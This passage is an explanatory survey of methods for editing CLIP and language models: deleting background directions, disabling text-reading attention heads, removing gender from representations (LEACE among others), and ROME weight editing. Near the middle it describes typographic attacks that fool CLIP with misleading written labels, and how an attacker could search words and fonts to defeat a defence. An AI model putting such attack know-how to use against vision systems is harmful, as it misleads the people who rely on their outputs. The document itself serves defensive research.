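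A language model, GPT-5-mini, then rated from 1 to 5 how closely each set of terms related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers set the singular value to zero for every part that scored 3 or more. This weight edit changes the head's output at every position, including the image patches, whereas the 2023 edit changed only the final vector.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%. Zeroing the same number of random singular values lowered worst-group accuracy to an average of 45.1% over five runs. When the researchers repeated the removal of whole heads, worst-group accuracy was 68.0%, so editing parts of heads seems to be better by 2.6 points.

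However, Gentile and colleagues set the heads to zero in this comparison, while Gandelsman and colleagues had set them to their averages and reached 72.9% with the same kind of model. The newer method therefore beats only the weaker version of the older one. Its main advantage is that researchers can find out what each part does without running a large set of pictures through the model. Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, which is slightly too strong, because they used the average image vector of a large photograph collection to line up the parts with the text.

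The researchers also tried to make CLIP avoid unsafe content, such as nudity and violence. The test uses pairs of safe and unsafe pictures with captions. The model should rank the matching safe item among its top ten results, whether the query is safe or unsafe. The researchers set the singular value to zero for parts strongly related to unsafe content. They set it to −1 for moderately related parts, which reverses the output of those parts.

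The edit hardly helped. The share of correct results rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe picture queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. The researchers point out that their edited model did better than Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but so did the original model, which scored 75.1% on safe text compared with 74.5% after the edit. One likely reason for the weak result is that they edited only the image side, so an unsafe text query still produced the same vector as before.

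### Deleting concepts from the final vector

A simpler approach edits the vector that CLIP produces rather than the heads. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote each image vector as a sum of 50 directions, set the coefficients of the background directions to zero and added up the remaining terms.

They found the directions with a singular value decomposition of the vectors for many pictures, followed by a rotation called Varimax. The rotation is needed because the original directions often mix concepts. Suppose a picture of a butterfly has the coefficients (0.71, 0.71) and a picture of a screw has (0.71, −0.71). Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes these to (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each picture now uses one direction. Varimax finds the rotation that pushes the coefficients towards either large values or zero. The directions stay at right angles,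 so deleting one does not change the coefficients of the others.

The researchers also tested whether CLIP's vectors have preferred directions. They randomly rotated each picture's coefficients and compared the result with the real data. The two differed clearly for ImageNet pictures but not for images of random noise. This is evidence that the vectors have some structure, but it does not prove that each of the 50 directions stands for one concept.

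To find the background directions for Waterbirds, researchers matched each direction with descriptions that combined a type of bird with a type of background. They treated a direction as a background direction if its best matches shared a background but named different birds.

Removing these directions raised worst-group accuracy in ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, from 38.1% to 60.7%. This is a gain of 22.6 percentage points, or 59% of the original accuracy, though the paper calls it a 22.6% increase. Rebuilding the vectors from all 50 directions gave 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the background directions.

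The results on two other datasets are much weaker. iWildCam contains photographs of animals from automatic cameras in different places, and a model can learn to rely on the scenery around a particular camera. Editing the model raised its accuracy from 6.23% to 18.8%. But the share of pictures it recognised in each class, averaged over the 182 classes, rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%. A model that gave the same answer for every picture would score 1 ÷ 182, or 0.55%. The edited model may therefore have become more accurate by choosing common classes more often, rather than by recognising more kinds of animals.

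The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, whether or not they wore glasses. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.1%, but rebuilding the vectors without deleting anything had already raised it to 74.9%.

In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) deleted background concepts at a still later stage, in a classifier trained on top of CLIP. The classifier receives scores for how well the picture matches each named concept in a list, and computes a weighted sum. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and some apply to the smaller or larger of two scores. For example, the sum might be 0.5 × beak + 0.3 × water + 0.2 × the smaller of the two. Deleting "water" sets the last two weights to zero and rescales the first to 1, without retraining.

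Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 46.5% to 68.3%. Another method, which removes background directions from CLIP's vectors, reached 58.8% in the same comparison, and a variant reached 64.1%. The 68.3% has a margin of 10.1 points, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also explain why deleting named concepts may not remove all of the background's influence. CLIP gives related concepts similar scores, and a picture of a cat's face can get a high score for "tail" even though no tail is visible. If a lake raises the score for "duck" as well as "lake", deleting "lake" removes only part of the lake's influence.

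### Disabling the heads that carry written words

Earlier defences against typographic attacks involved some training. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, learned a projection matrix, a table of numbers that maps CLIP's vectors onto a chosen set of directions. If some directions mainly encode spelling and others mainly encode objects, such a projection can keep one group and discard the other. Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead steered the model with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

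Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for a defence that needs no training. They wrote wrong labels on ImageNet pictures and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to recognise the object and one to recognise the written word. The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The word probe did badly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the model and ended above 99% accuracy. Attention layers added most of the information about the written word, while feed-forward layers tended to reduce it.

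The researchers then looked for the heads responsible. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of its attention to the picture that fell on the patches with text. For example, if a head updating the class token gives 0.5 of its attention to the class token itself, 0.4 to the patches with text and 0.1 to the rest of the picture, its score is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A few heads scored far above the average, and in ViT-B they were all in the second half of the model.

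The highest-scoring head in ViT-B attended more to pictures with added text than to the originals. Among the originals, it attended more to those that already contained text, such as a watermark. This suggests that the head responds to text in general, not just to the labels the researchers added.

The method tested heads in order from the highest score down and selected a head if disabling it improved accuracy on pictures with wrong labels. It stopped when accuracy on clean pictures had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The final selection never contained more than 10.1% of a model's heads. Disabling a head means setting what it adds to the class token to zero, while the image patches keep their usual updates.

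The researchers also changed how much attention these heads gave to the picture, to test whether the heads cause the errors. In the example above, raising the attention to the class token itself from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the attention to the text from 0.4 to 0.08. The attacks succeeded less often as the researchers moved more attention away from the picture, and more often when they moved attention towards it.

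In ViT-L, disabling the heads raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures with wrong labels written on them from 51.9% to 72.2%, while accuracy on the same 100 categories without added text fell only from 79.8% to 79.5%. The labels lowered accuracy by about 28 points in the original model and about 7 in the edited one, so the edit prevented roughly three-quarters of the loss.

Results on real photographs with misleading text varied more. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0% on the RTA-100 collection, from 61.8% to 76.4% on a second, and only from 50.6% to 60.6% on a third, Disentangling. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a trained token to the captions, reached 82.8% on Disentangling but did less well on the other two. Defense-Prefix changes only the text side, so the image vectors must still contain enough information about the object for a better caption to match it.

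The edit should make CLIP worse at reading, because it disables the heads that carry words to the class token. Hufe and colleagues recommend their edited models for uses where the danger of misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading it. Accuracy on most clean pictures is a poor measure of this loss, since recognising a dog, for example, rarely depends on text. ViT-L's largest drop on clean pictures was 1.7 points, on a test of aircraft types, possibly because the writing on an aircraft can help to identify it.

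One intended use is medicine. The researchers tested a version of CLIP trained to recognise skin cancer from photographs, a task that requires little reading. Written labels in the images lowered its accuracy by up to 22%. Disabling text heads recovered much of the loss, with gains of up to 19.3%, and also improved accuracy on images without written labels in three of four datasets.

The defence may not help vision-language models such as LLaVA, because they use CLIP's vectors for the image patches, which still contain the text after the edit. This fits Westerhoff and colleagues' finding that giving LLaVA a more resistant image encoder brought no clear gain. The edit therefore does not produce the model many users would want, one that can read a note on a teapot and still call the object a teapot.

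Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat the defence, arguing that this is not feasible because an attacker cannot use gradients to improve a piece of text. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep those that work, which is how Goh and colleagues found some of their attacks. The accuracy figures therefore apply to attackers who do not know about the edit.

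### Which results can be compared

The table gives accuracy before and after each edit. For Waterbirds, it is the accuracy on the worst group.

| Edit | Version of CLIP | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location heads set to their averages | ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Location heads set to zero | ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 47.9% | 68.0% |
| Background singular values set to zero | ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 47.9% | 70.6% |
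| Background directions deleted from the final vector | ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds | 38.1% | 60.7% |
| Background concepts deleted from a trained classifier | ViT-L/14, larger pictures | Waterbirds | 46.5% | 68.3% |
| Text heads disabled | ViT-L | RTA-100, misleading text | 54.4% | 71.0% |
| Text heads disabled | ViT-L | ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | ViT-L | RTA-100, misleading text | 54.4% | 62.2% |
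| Defense-Prefix | ViT-L | ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8% | 81.7% |

The second and third rows can be compared directly because Gentile and colleagues produced both with the same model and test. The first row is almost comparable with them, but its slightly different starting accuracy suggests a small difference in the set-up, such as the wording of the captions. The last four rows can be compared with each other, but Defense-Prefix had an advantage on clean ImageNet pictures because Hufe and colleagues trained it on pictures from the same categories.

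The methods were tested under different conditions, so their similar figures do not show that they are equally good. The result for deleting directions from the final vector comes from a smaller model that was less accurate before the edit. Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 Waterbirds pictures, the size of the training set, so they may have measured accuracy on different pictures from the other researchers. The methods in the first four rows used only captions, while Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a classifier on Waterbirds. The transcoder circuit also relied on a trained classifier, since it raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 71% by changing the input to a trained probe.

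### Why it helps if one component carries the association

An editor can remove an association without doing much other damage if a few components carry most of it and contribute little to anything else. Suppose a model has 20 attention heads, and one of them carries 80% of the influence of written words but only 5% of the evidence about objects. Disabling that head removes most of the influence of written words and little of the evidence about objects. If every head instead carries 5% of both, the editor has to disable 16 heads to remove the same 80%, which also removes 80% of the evidence about objects.

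Written words in CLIP are close to the first case. Information about them reaches the class token late and through a small share of the heads, while information about objects builds up over many layers. With a method not specific to text, Gandelsman and colleagues had also found a head in ViT-L whose top descriptions were all about letters.

Information about backgrounds seems less concentrated. Several heads encode location, and removing them worked far better in ViT-L than in ViT-H. ViT-H, the larger model, may spread this information over more heads or pass more of it through later layers, but the researchers may also have missed some relevant heads when they read the heads' descriptions.

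Unsafe content is probably harder still, because it covers subjects as different as self-harm, nudity and illegal activity. Gentile and colleagues searched for parts related to seven such categories. A few heads are unlikely to handle all seven and little else, and many of the relevant parts may also help CLIP recognise harmless things, such as a kitchen knife or a person at the beach.

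## Can social stereotypes be removed from a model's representations?

Researchers can weaken stereotypes in a model's representations, but nobody has shown how to remove them completely. The simplest method finds a direction that represents an attribute such as gender and deletes it. Doing this to word vectors lowered the share of stereotyped analogies from 19% to 6%, but a classifier could still predict from the edited vectors, with 89% accuracy, whether a word had been associated with men or women. Later methods have made CLIP's search results more balanced, but many of them remove the attribute itself, which a model may need to describe a person correctly.

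### Removing a gender direction from word vectors

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word vectors, each made up of 300 numbers, that a program called word2vec had learned from Google News articles. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the difference between two vectors can capture a relation. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". The same arithmetic produces the analogy in the paper's title. The researchers warned that a search engine using these vectors could rank John's web page above Mary's for a query about computer science students, even if the pages differed only in the name.

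To find the gender direction, they subtracted the vectors of ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and took the one direction that explained most of the variation among the differences. If *g* is this direction, with a length of 1, the edited vector for a word *w* is

*w*′ = (*w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*) / |*w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*|

The top of the fraction removes the gender component, and dividing by the length makes the result a unit vector again.

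Suppose *g* is (1, 0), "she" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.8). "Receptionist" has a similarity of 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". Its gender component is 0.6, so the edit subtracts (0.6, 0), which leaves (0, 0.8), and rescales the result to (0, 1). "Receptionist" now has a similarity of 0.6 with both pronouns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues exempted words such as "queen" and "father" from this edit because gender is part of their definition, and removing it would lose some of their meaning. They picked 218 such words by hand and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word such as "babysit" would be equally similar to both. This second step can remove useful distinctions, since "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation," and "grandmother" is not.

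Crowd workers in the United States then judged 150 analogies that the vectors produced for "she" and "he". A majority of the workers saw a stereotype in 19% of them before the edit and in 6% after it. The edited vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of word vectors changed by no more than 0.4 points.

### Why the grouping survives

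Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this edit mostly hides the stereotypes. They took the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women before the edit, leaving out words with a gender by definition. A clustering algorithm given no gender labels sorted the edited vectors into two groups that matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. The classifier was more accurate (96.5%) on vectors from a second method, which trained new vectors with most of the gender information in a single entry.

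The grouping can survive deletion of the gender direction because that direction contributes little to most similarities between words. The similarity of two unit vectors is a sum of contributions from every direction, and the gender direction contributes the product of the two words' gender components. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute gender component of 0.08 across 327 occupations. For two words with components of that size, deleting the gender direction changes their similarity by only 0.0064.

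Suppose the first of three entries stands for gender, and the words have these vectors:

- nurse: (2, 3, 1)
- receptionist: (2, 3, 0)
- captain: (−2, 0, 3)
- boss: (−2, 1, 3)

Setting the first entry to zero removes the gender direction, but "nurse" still has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "receptionist" and only 0.32 with "captain". A classifier can recover the old association by checking whether the second entry is larger than the third.

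Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this problem and called it indirect bias. By their measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After the edit, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations closest to "softball". They had no reliable way to measure the effect across the whole vocabulary, and Gonen and Goldberg's tests suggest that most of the grouping remained.

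Not all of the grouping is a stereotype, however. The words most associated with men included "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp", which would be similar to one another in any text about sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep such similarities. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a classifier for job applications that had learned from past decisions to favour men could use these words as a substitute for gender. The same similarity can be useful in a search for sports news and harmful in hiring, so an editor cannot tell from the vectors alone whether to remove it.

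### What LEACE proves

Deleting one chosen direction leaves others that predict gender. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute, such as gender, exactly when all the groups it defines have the same average vector. In the four-word example, the edited vectors average (0, 3, 0.5) for the words associated with women and (0, 0.5, 3) for the others, so a linear classifier can still separate the two groups.

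The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. With the usual loss functions, which are convex, variation around this average cannot lower the expected loss. If all groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives the same answer for every input.

The paper also derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal, called least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. For two groups, its formula comes down to

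*r*(*x*) = *x* − *δ* × (*δ* · Σ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)) / (*δ* · Σ⁻¹*δ*)

Here *μ* is the average vector, *δ* is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot.

Suppose the two entries of a vector are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1, and the groups' averages differ by (2, 1). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. For a vector that lies (2, 0) from the average, the fraction is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, so LEACE subtracts half of (2, 1), which leaves (1, −0.5). Over all vectors, the average squared change is 2.5, compared with 3.4 for deleting the direction (2, 1), as the word-vector method does. Both edits make the groups' averages equal, but LEACE disturbs the rest of the information less.

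The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose an edit leaves one number per person, either −2 or 2 for women and either −1 or 1 for men, with all four values equally common. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier trained with a standard loss gives the number a weight of zero. A classifier that squares the number gets 4 for women and 1 for men and makes no mistakes. Even a simple cutoff at 1.5 would be right for three-quarters of the people. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns expected loss rather than accuracy.

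A network's later layers are nonlinear, so they may recover an attribute that an edit has hidden from linear classifiers. The researchers therefore also applied LEACE to every layer in turn, calculating each edit from activations already changed by the earlier edits. When they removed part-of-speech information this way from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on part-of-speech information. The experiment did not involve stereotypes, and each edit still guaranteed only that linear classifiers could not recover the attribute at that layer. The researchers suspect that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering an attribute without destroying useful information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated.

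The researchers tested LEACE on gender, using BERT vectors of biographies like those in the circuit experiment. They measured the gap between women and men in how often a classifier identified their profession correctly, combined over all professions. LEACE lowered this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The refitted classifier was linear, so nonlinearity does not explain why the gap grew again.

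### When the attribute and the task go together

One likely explanation is that averages can be equal over everyone but still differ within a profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if an attribute is associated with the task, an edit cannot hide it from linear classifiers both overall and within each class of the task, such as a profession, unless the edit also removes the linear information about the task.

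Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and the rest are professors, while 20% of the men are nurses. A perfect score for being a nurse would be 1 for nurses and 0 for professors, whatever their gender. Women would then average 0.8 and men 0.2. An edit that equalises these averages could subtract 0.3 from every woman's score and add 0.3 to every man's:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
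| Female nurses | 1 | 0.7 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 1.3 |
| Female professors | 0 | −0.3 |
| Male professors | 0 | 0.3 |

Both genders now average 0.5, but nurses' scores differ by gender, which they did not before. Female nurses are also harder to tell from male professors, because their scores now differ by only 0.4.

He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that removes the attribute within each class instead. They were interested in privacy, and tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, although a test over all patients had not detected it. The new version restored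 most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost, but left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did.

How to remove a stereotype depends on what people object to. Removing gender within each profession should stop a classifier from treating male and female nurses differently. But this method is designed to keep the overall association between nursing and women, so it would not help someone who wants that association gone.

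### Removing gender from captions

In a model such as CLIP, an editor can also change only the text vectors. Suppose the first entry of each vector represents gender, and photographs of a female and a male doctor have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). If the caption "doctor" has the vector (−0.3, 0.95), it scores 0.58 with the woman's photograph and 0.94 with the man's. Deleting the gender entry from this caption alone gives both photographs a score of 0.76. The image vectors still contain gender, so a search for "woman" works as before.

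Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, edited only the text side in this way. They found the direction to delete from captions such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", without any pictures or training. Because a few captions give only a rough estimate, they added a correction. It uses pairs that should become the same after the edit, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and shrinks the differences between them. For a single pair with the difference *d*, the correction multiplies that difference by

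1 / (1 + *λ*|*d*|²)

where *λ* sets the strength. At their value of 1,000, a difference of length 0.1 shrinks to about 9% of its size.

The task on CelebA is to recognise hair colour, but a model can use gender as a shortcut. The full method raised CLIP ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 72.8% to 76.1%, while its average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2%. In a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.9% to 82.2% and average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 84.4%.

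To test for social bias, Chuang and colleagues searched FairFace, a collection of faces with balanced groups, using captions such as "a photo of a smart person". They measured the skew of the top 1,000 results:

skew = the largest value, over all groups, of log(share of the results / equal share)

If 614 of the 1,000 faces are of men, the gender skew is log(0.614 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.206, which was the average before the edit for both versions of CLIP tested. The edit lowered it to 0.102 in ViT-B/32, equivalent to about 55% of faces being of the more common gender, but only to 0.200 in ViT-L/14. The skew for race fell more in ViT-L/14, the larger model, where it went from 0.768 to 0.461, than in ViT-B/32, where it went from 0.743 to 0.638.

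The researchers also edited the captions that the image generator Stable Diffusion receives from CLIP. They tested the edit on 20 professions they had not used to calculate it, with human raters labelling the people in 500 generated pictures per model. The gender imbalance fell from the equivalent of about 83% of one gender to about 76%, so one gender probably still had a clear majority in most professions.

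### Switching off features for gender, age and race

In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026), An, Jang and colleagues edited CLIP with sparse autoencoders. They trained one on the image side, using FairFace, and one on the text side, using captions about people. A feature counted as specific to a group, such as women, if it was active on at least 90% of that group's examples but on less than 90% of every other group's. For each group, they switched off the specific feature with the highest average activation, which they call a "social neuron".

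The autoencoder's reconstruction loses some information, so they mixed the edited reconstruction *v̂* with the original vector *v*:

*v*′ = *α* *v̂* + (1 − *α*) *v*

Most of their results use an *α* of 0.6. The table shows the gender skew, multiplied by 100, for searches of FairFace with CLIP ViT-B/16. Bend-VLM is an earlier method that calculates a new edit for each search.

| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
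|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Chuang and colleagues' projection | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 | 52.0 |
| Bend-VLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Features off, image side | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Features off, text side | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |

For occupations, the text edit lowered the more common gender's share from the equivalent of about 70% to 59%. The projection made the results for occupations and stereotypes worse, so a gain on one set of captions may not carry over to another. In a larger version of CLIP, editing the image side worked better than editing the text side, and better than a method that looks for bias neurons in CLIP's own layers. The neuron method lowered the skew for occupations from 31.5 to 23.5, while editing the features lowered it to 20.4. The neuron method also raised the skew for activities from 23.2 to 26.0.

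A control casts doubt on the image-side result for gender. An and colleagues measured a skew of 14.1 when they switched off random features and 13.9 when they switched off the gender features. At an *α* of 1, the skews were 10.6 and 10.5, respectively. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from replacing the image vector with an imperfect reconstruction.

The accuracy results support this explanation. On ten easily recognised ImageNet categories, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.5% at an *α* of 0.6 and to 59.1% at an *α* of 1. A model that returned faces at random would have almost no gender skew, because FairFace is balanced. A lower skew can therefore mean the model has become worse at searching rather than fairer.

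The comparison with random features was more favourable for the other attributes. At an *α* of 1, switching off the age features lowered age skew to 72.7, compared with 90.1 for random features, and switching off the race features lowered racial skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6. But switching off the age features also affected the other attributes: gender skew was lower than without the gender features (9.2), and racial skew rose to 63.0. On the text side, the gender features had almost no effect on age skew.

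An and colleagues also tested two vision-language models. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of questions with significantly different rates of "yes" for pictures of men and women fell from 0.62 to 0.50. Its score on MME, a general test, rose slightly, from 1,440 to 1,454. In InternVL2, such differences fell by 40% to 50%, but average general performance also fell, by 4 to 10 points. InternVL2 became better at answering that a picture did not contain enough information to decide, and its accuracy on questions about gender rose from 83.8% to 86.7%.

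Other methods try to limit the damage from an imperfect reconstruction. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the features only to find directions, then removes those directions from the original image vector. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) finds attention heads that carry an unwanted attribute and replaces their output with its average, then strengthens the evidence for the correct class in other heads.

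### Removing the link instead of the concept

Removing gender from a model can make it rely more on stereotypes. Suppose a model chooses the pronoun for a photograph of a female firefighter by adding up evidence. Her face contributes +2 towards "her", and her uniform contributes −1.5 because the training captions mostly described male firefighters. The total is +0.5, so the model correctly writes "her". If an edit removes all evidence of gender from faces, only the −1.5 remains, and the model writes "his". If an edit instead removes the link between the uniform and gender, the +2 from her face remains, and the model still writes "her".

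An edit to weaken CLIP's link between Islam and terrorism should leave the model able to recognise a mosque. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) argues that deleting the entries in CLIP's vectors that are most associated with gender is bound to make the vectors worse, because information is lost.

Bolukbasi and colleagues and Chuang and colleagues tried to remove only the link between a group and a stereotype. The former left words such as "queen" unchanged, and the latter left the image vectors unchanged. Both methods require someone to decide which words or captions should be neutral. That is fairly easy for "doctor", but harder for "bearded person", where an association with men helps the model find the right pictures. An and colleagues' image edit comes closer to removing the concept of the group, because it switches off features for the groups. Their accuracy test on ten ImageNet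 categories cannot show whether the edited CLIP can still find a photograph of a woman when asked for one.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model should represent such attributes explicitly. One view is that representing them makes biased behaviour possible. *LEACE* argues that a model cannot use an attribute if nothing in its activations predicts it. On this view, the more completely gender is removed, the less unequal the treatment should be. The smaller gap on biographies supports this, but the rebound after refitting indicates that an edit can meet its mathematical target and still leave enough information for unequal treatment.

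The opposing view is that a model needs to represent a sensitive subject to handle it well, as Goh and colleagues suggested for hate speech. If so, removing gender from its representations should cause more errors for people who don't fit a stereotype, because the model would fall back on clues such as a uniform. The view also implies that a model could become fairer while still recognising gender.

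A result in *debiaSAE* (2024) is consistent with that last prediction. The researchers used VisoGender, which tests whether a model can match a picture of someone at work with the right pronoun, so a model that ignored gender would do badly. Their best edit with a sparse autoencoder raised the score of PaliGemma, a vision-language model, from 0.58 to 0.69 on one part of the test and from 0.52 to 0.68 on a harder version. Prompting the model to avoid assumptions about gender made no difference. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best technique for each dataset.

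The two views may be compatible if they apply to different tasks. A search for "firefighter" does not require information about gender, but a description of a particular firefighter may. Removing that information could only help the search, provided it still finds firefighters. Testing an edited model on both tasks, with pictures of female firefighters and male nurses, would show whether the edit had removed the link between gender and occupation or the concept of gender itself.

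Editing neurons to remove gender stereotypes without damaging factual knowledge of gender may be impossible if the same neurons serve both. *GKnow* (2026) studies this in the language models Llama and Olmo by comparing neurons that matter for factual gender with neurons that matter for stereotypes, and ablating those that appear only in the second set. It also shows that measurements of stereotypes can be sensitive to wording. When the researchers asked Olmo which gender doctors usually are, changing "men or women" to "women or men" in the question changed the gender in its most likely answer. An edit that changes the answer to one wording may therefore not have removed the stereotype. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026), the researchers instead deactivate gender neurons and test whether a model can rewrite sentences in a feminine,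 masculine or neutral form without changing their meaning.

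## Can one association be rewritten in the weights without changing others?

A small change to one layer's weights can rewrite an association and leave most unrelated answers as they were. But it can also affect similar inputs, and it often fails to update facts that should follow from the new association. The best-known method, ROME, can make a language model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. A similar edit stopped CLIP from classifying household objects as iPods when they had a note reading "iPod" stuck to them. In captioning models, changing about five neurons replaced "bird" with "horse", but the edit seems to have changed the word the model writes rather than what it recognises.

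### Where a language model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". The researchers ran each such prompt three times, a procedure they call causal tracing. In the first run, they saved all the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle", so the model usually stopped giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the same noise but restored the vector at one token and one layer to its saved value.

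If restoring the vector brings the answer back, the information needed for the answer passes through that point. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 60% in the first run, 10% with noise and 35% after the restoration. The noise lowered the probability by 50 percentage points, and restoring that single vector recovered 25 of them.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector for the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward layers accounted for most of this recovery. Restoring their output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers held the feed-forward layers at their noisy values, restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped, so the effect of those early vectors depends on the feed-forward layers that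 follow.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recognise a subject and add what the model has learned about it. They suggested that attention in the upper layers then moves this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, and tested this by trying to write new facts into a single layer.

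### Giving a stored key a new value

Geva and colleagues described a feed-forward layer as a store in which every neuron has its own key and value. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) instead treats the whole list of neuron activations as one key, *k*, and the layer's output as one value, *v*. The layer's second table of weights, *W*, turns the key into the value. To change a fact, ROME edits *W* so that the subject's key produces a new value.

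For the key, Meng and colleagues averaged the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over texts with different random openings. For the value, they used gradient descent to find an output vector that made the model answer "Paris". They added a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it would still describe a tower. They then changed the weights to

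*W*′ = *W* + Λ (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v* − *W k*) / (*k* · *C*⁻¹*k*)

The difference *v* − *W k* is the new output minus the old one. *C* is a table, estimated from Wikipedia text, of how strongly the neurons are active alone and together. The raised T means that the list *C*⁻¹*k* is written as a row. Multiplying the column Λ by this row gives a rank-one table, which means that every row is a multiple of the same list.

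Suppose the layer has two neurons and *W* passes their activations on unchanged. The key for the Space Needle is (2, 1), so the output is (2, 1), and the editor wants (2, 5). In ordinary text, the average squared activation is 4 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, and the two are unrelated. *C*⁻¹*k* is then (0.5, 1), and *k* · *C*⁻¹*k* is 1 + 1 = 2. The gap between the wanted and current outputs is (0, 4), and dividing it by 2 gives Λ = (0, 2). The first row of *W* stays at (1, 0), and the second changes from (0, 1) to (1, 3). The new output for the Space Needle is (2, 2 + 3) = (2, 5).

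The edit also affects every other subject whose key overlaps with this one. For a key *q*, the output moves by the gap multiplied by

(*q* · *C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k* · *C*⁻¹*k*)

Another building with the key (2, 0) would get half of the change, which would move its output from (2, 0) to (2, 2). Without *C* in the formula, it would get four-fifths. A subject with the key (0, 1) would also get half of the change, but only one-fifth without *C*. *C* therefore reduces the change to patterns that are common in ordinary text, but increases it for rarer ones. The increase could be a drawback for associations with small groups of people, if their names produce unusual keys.

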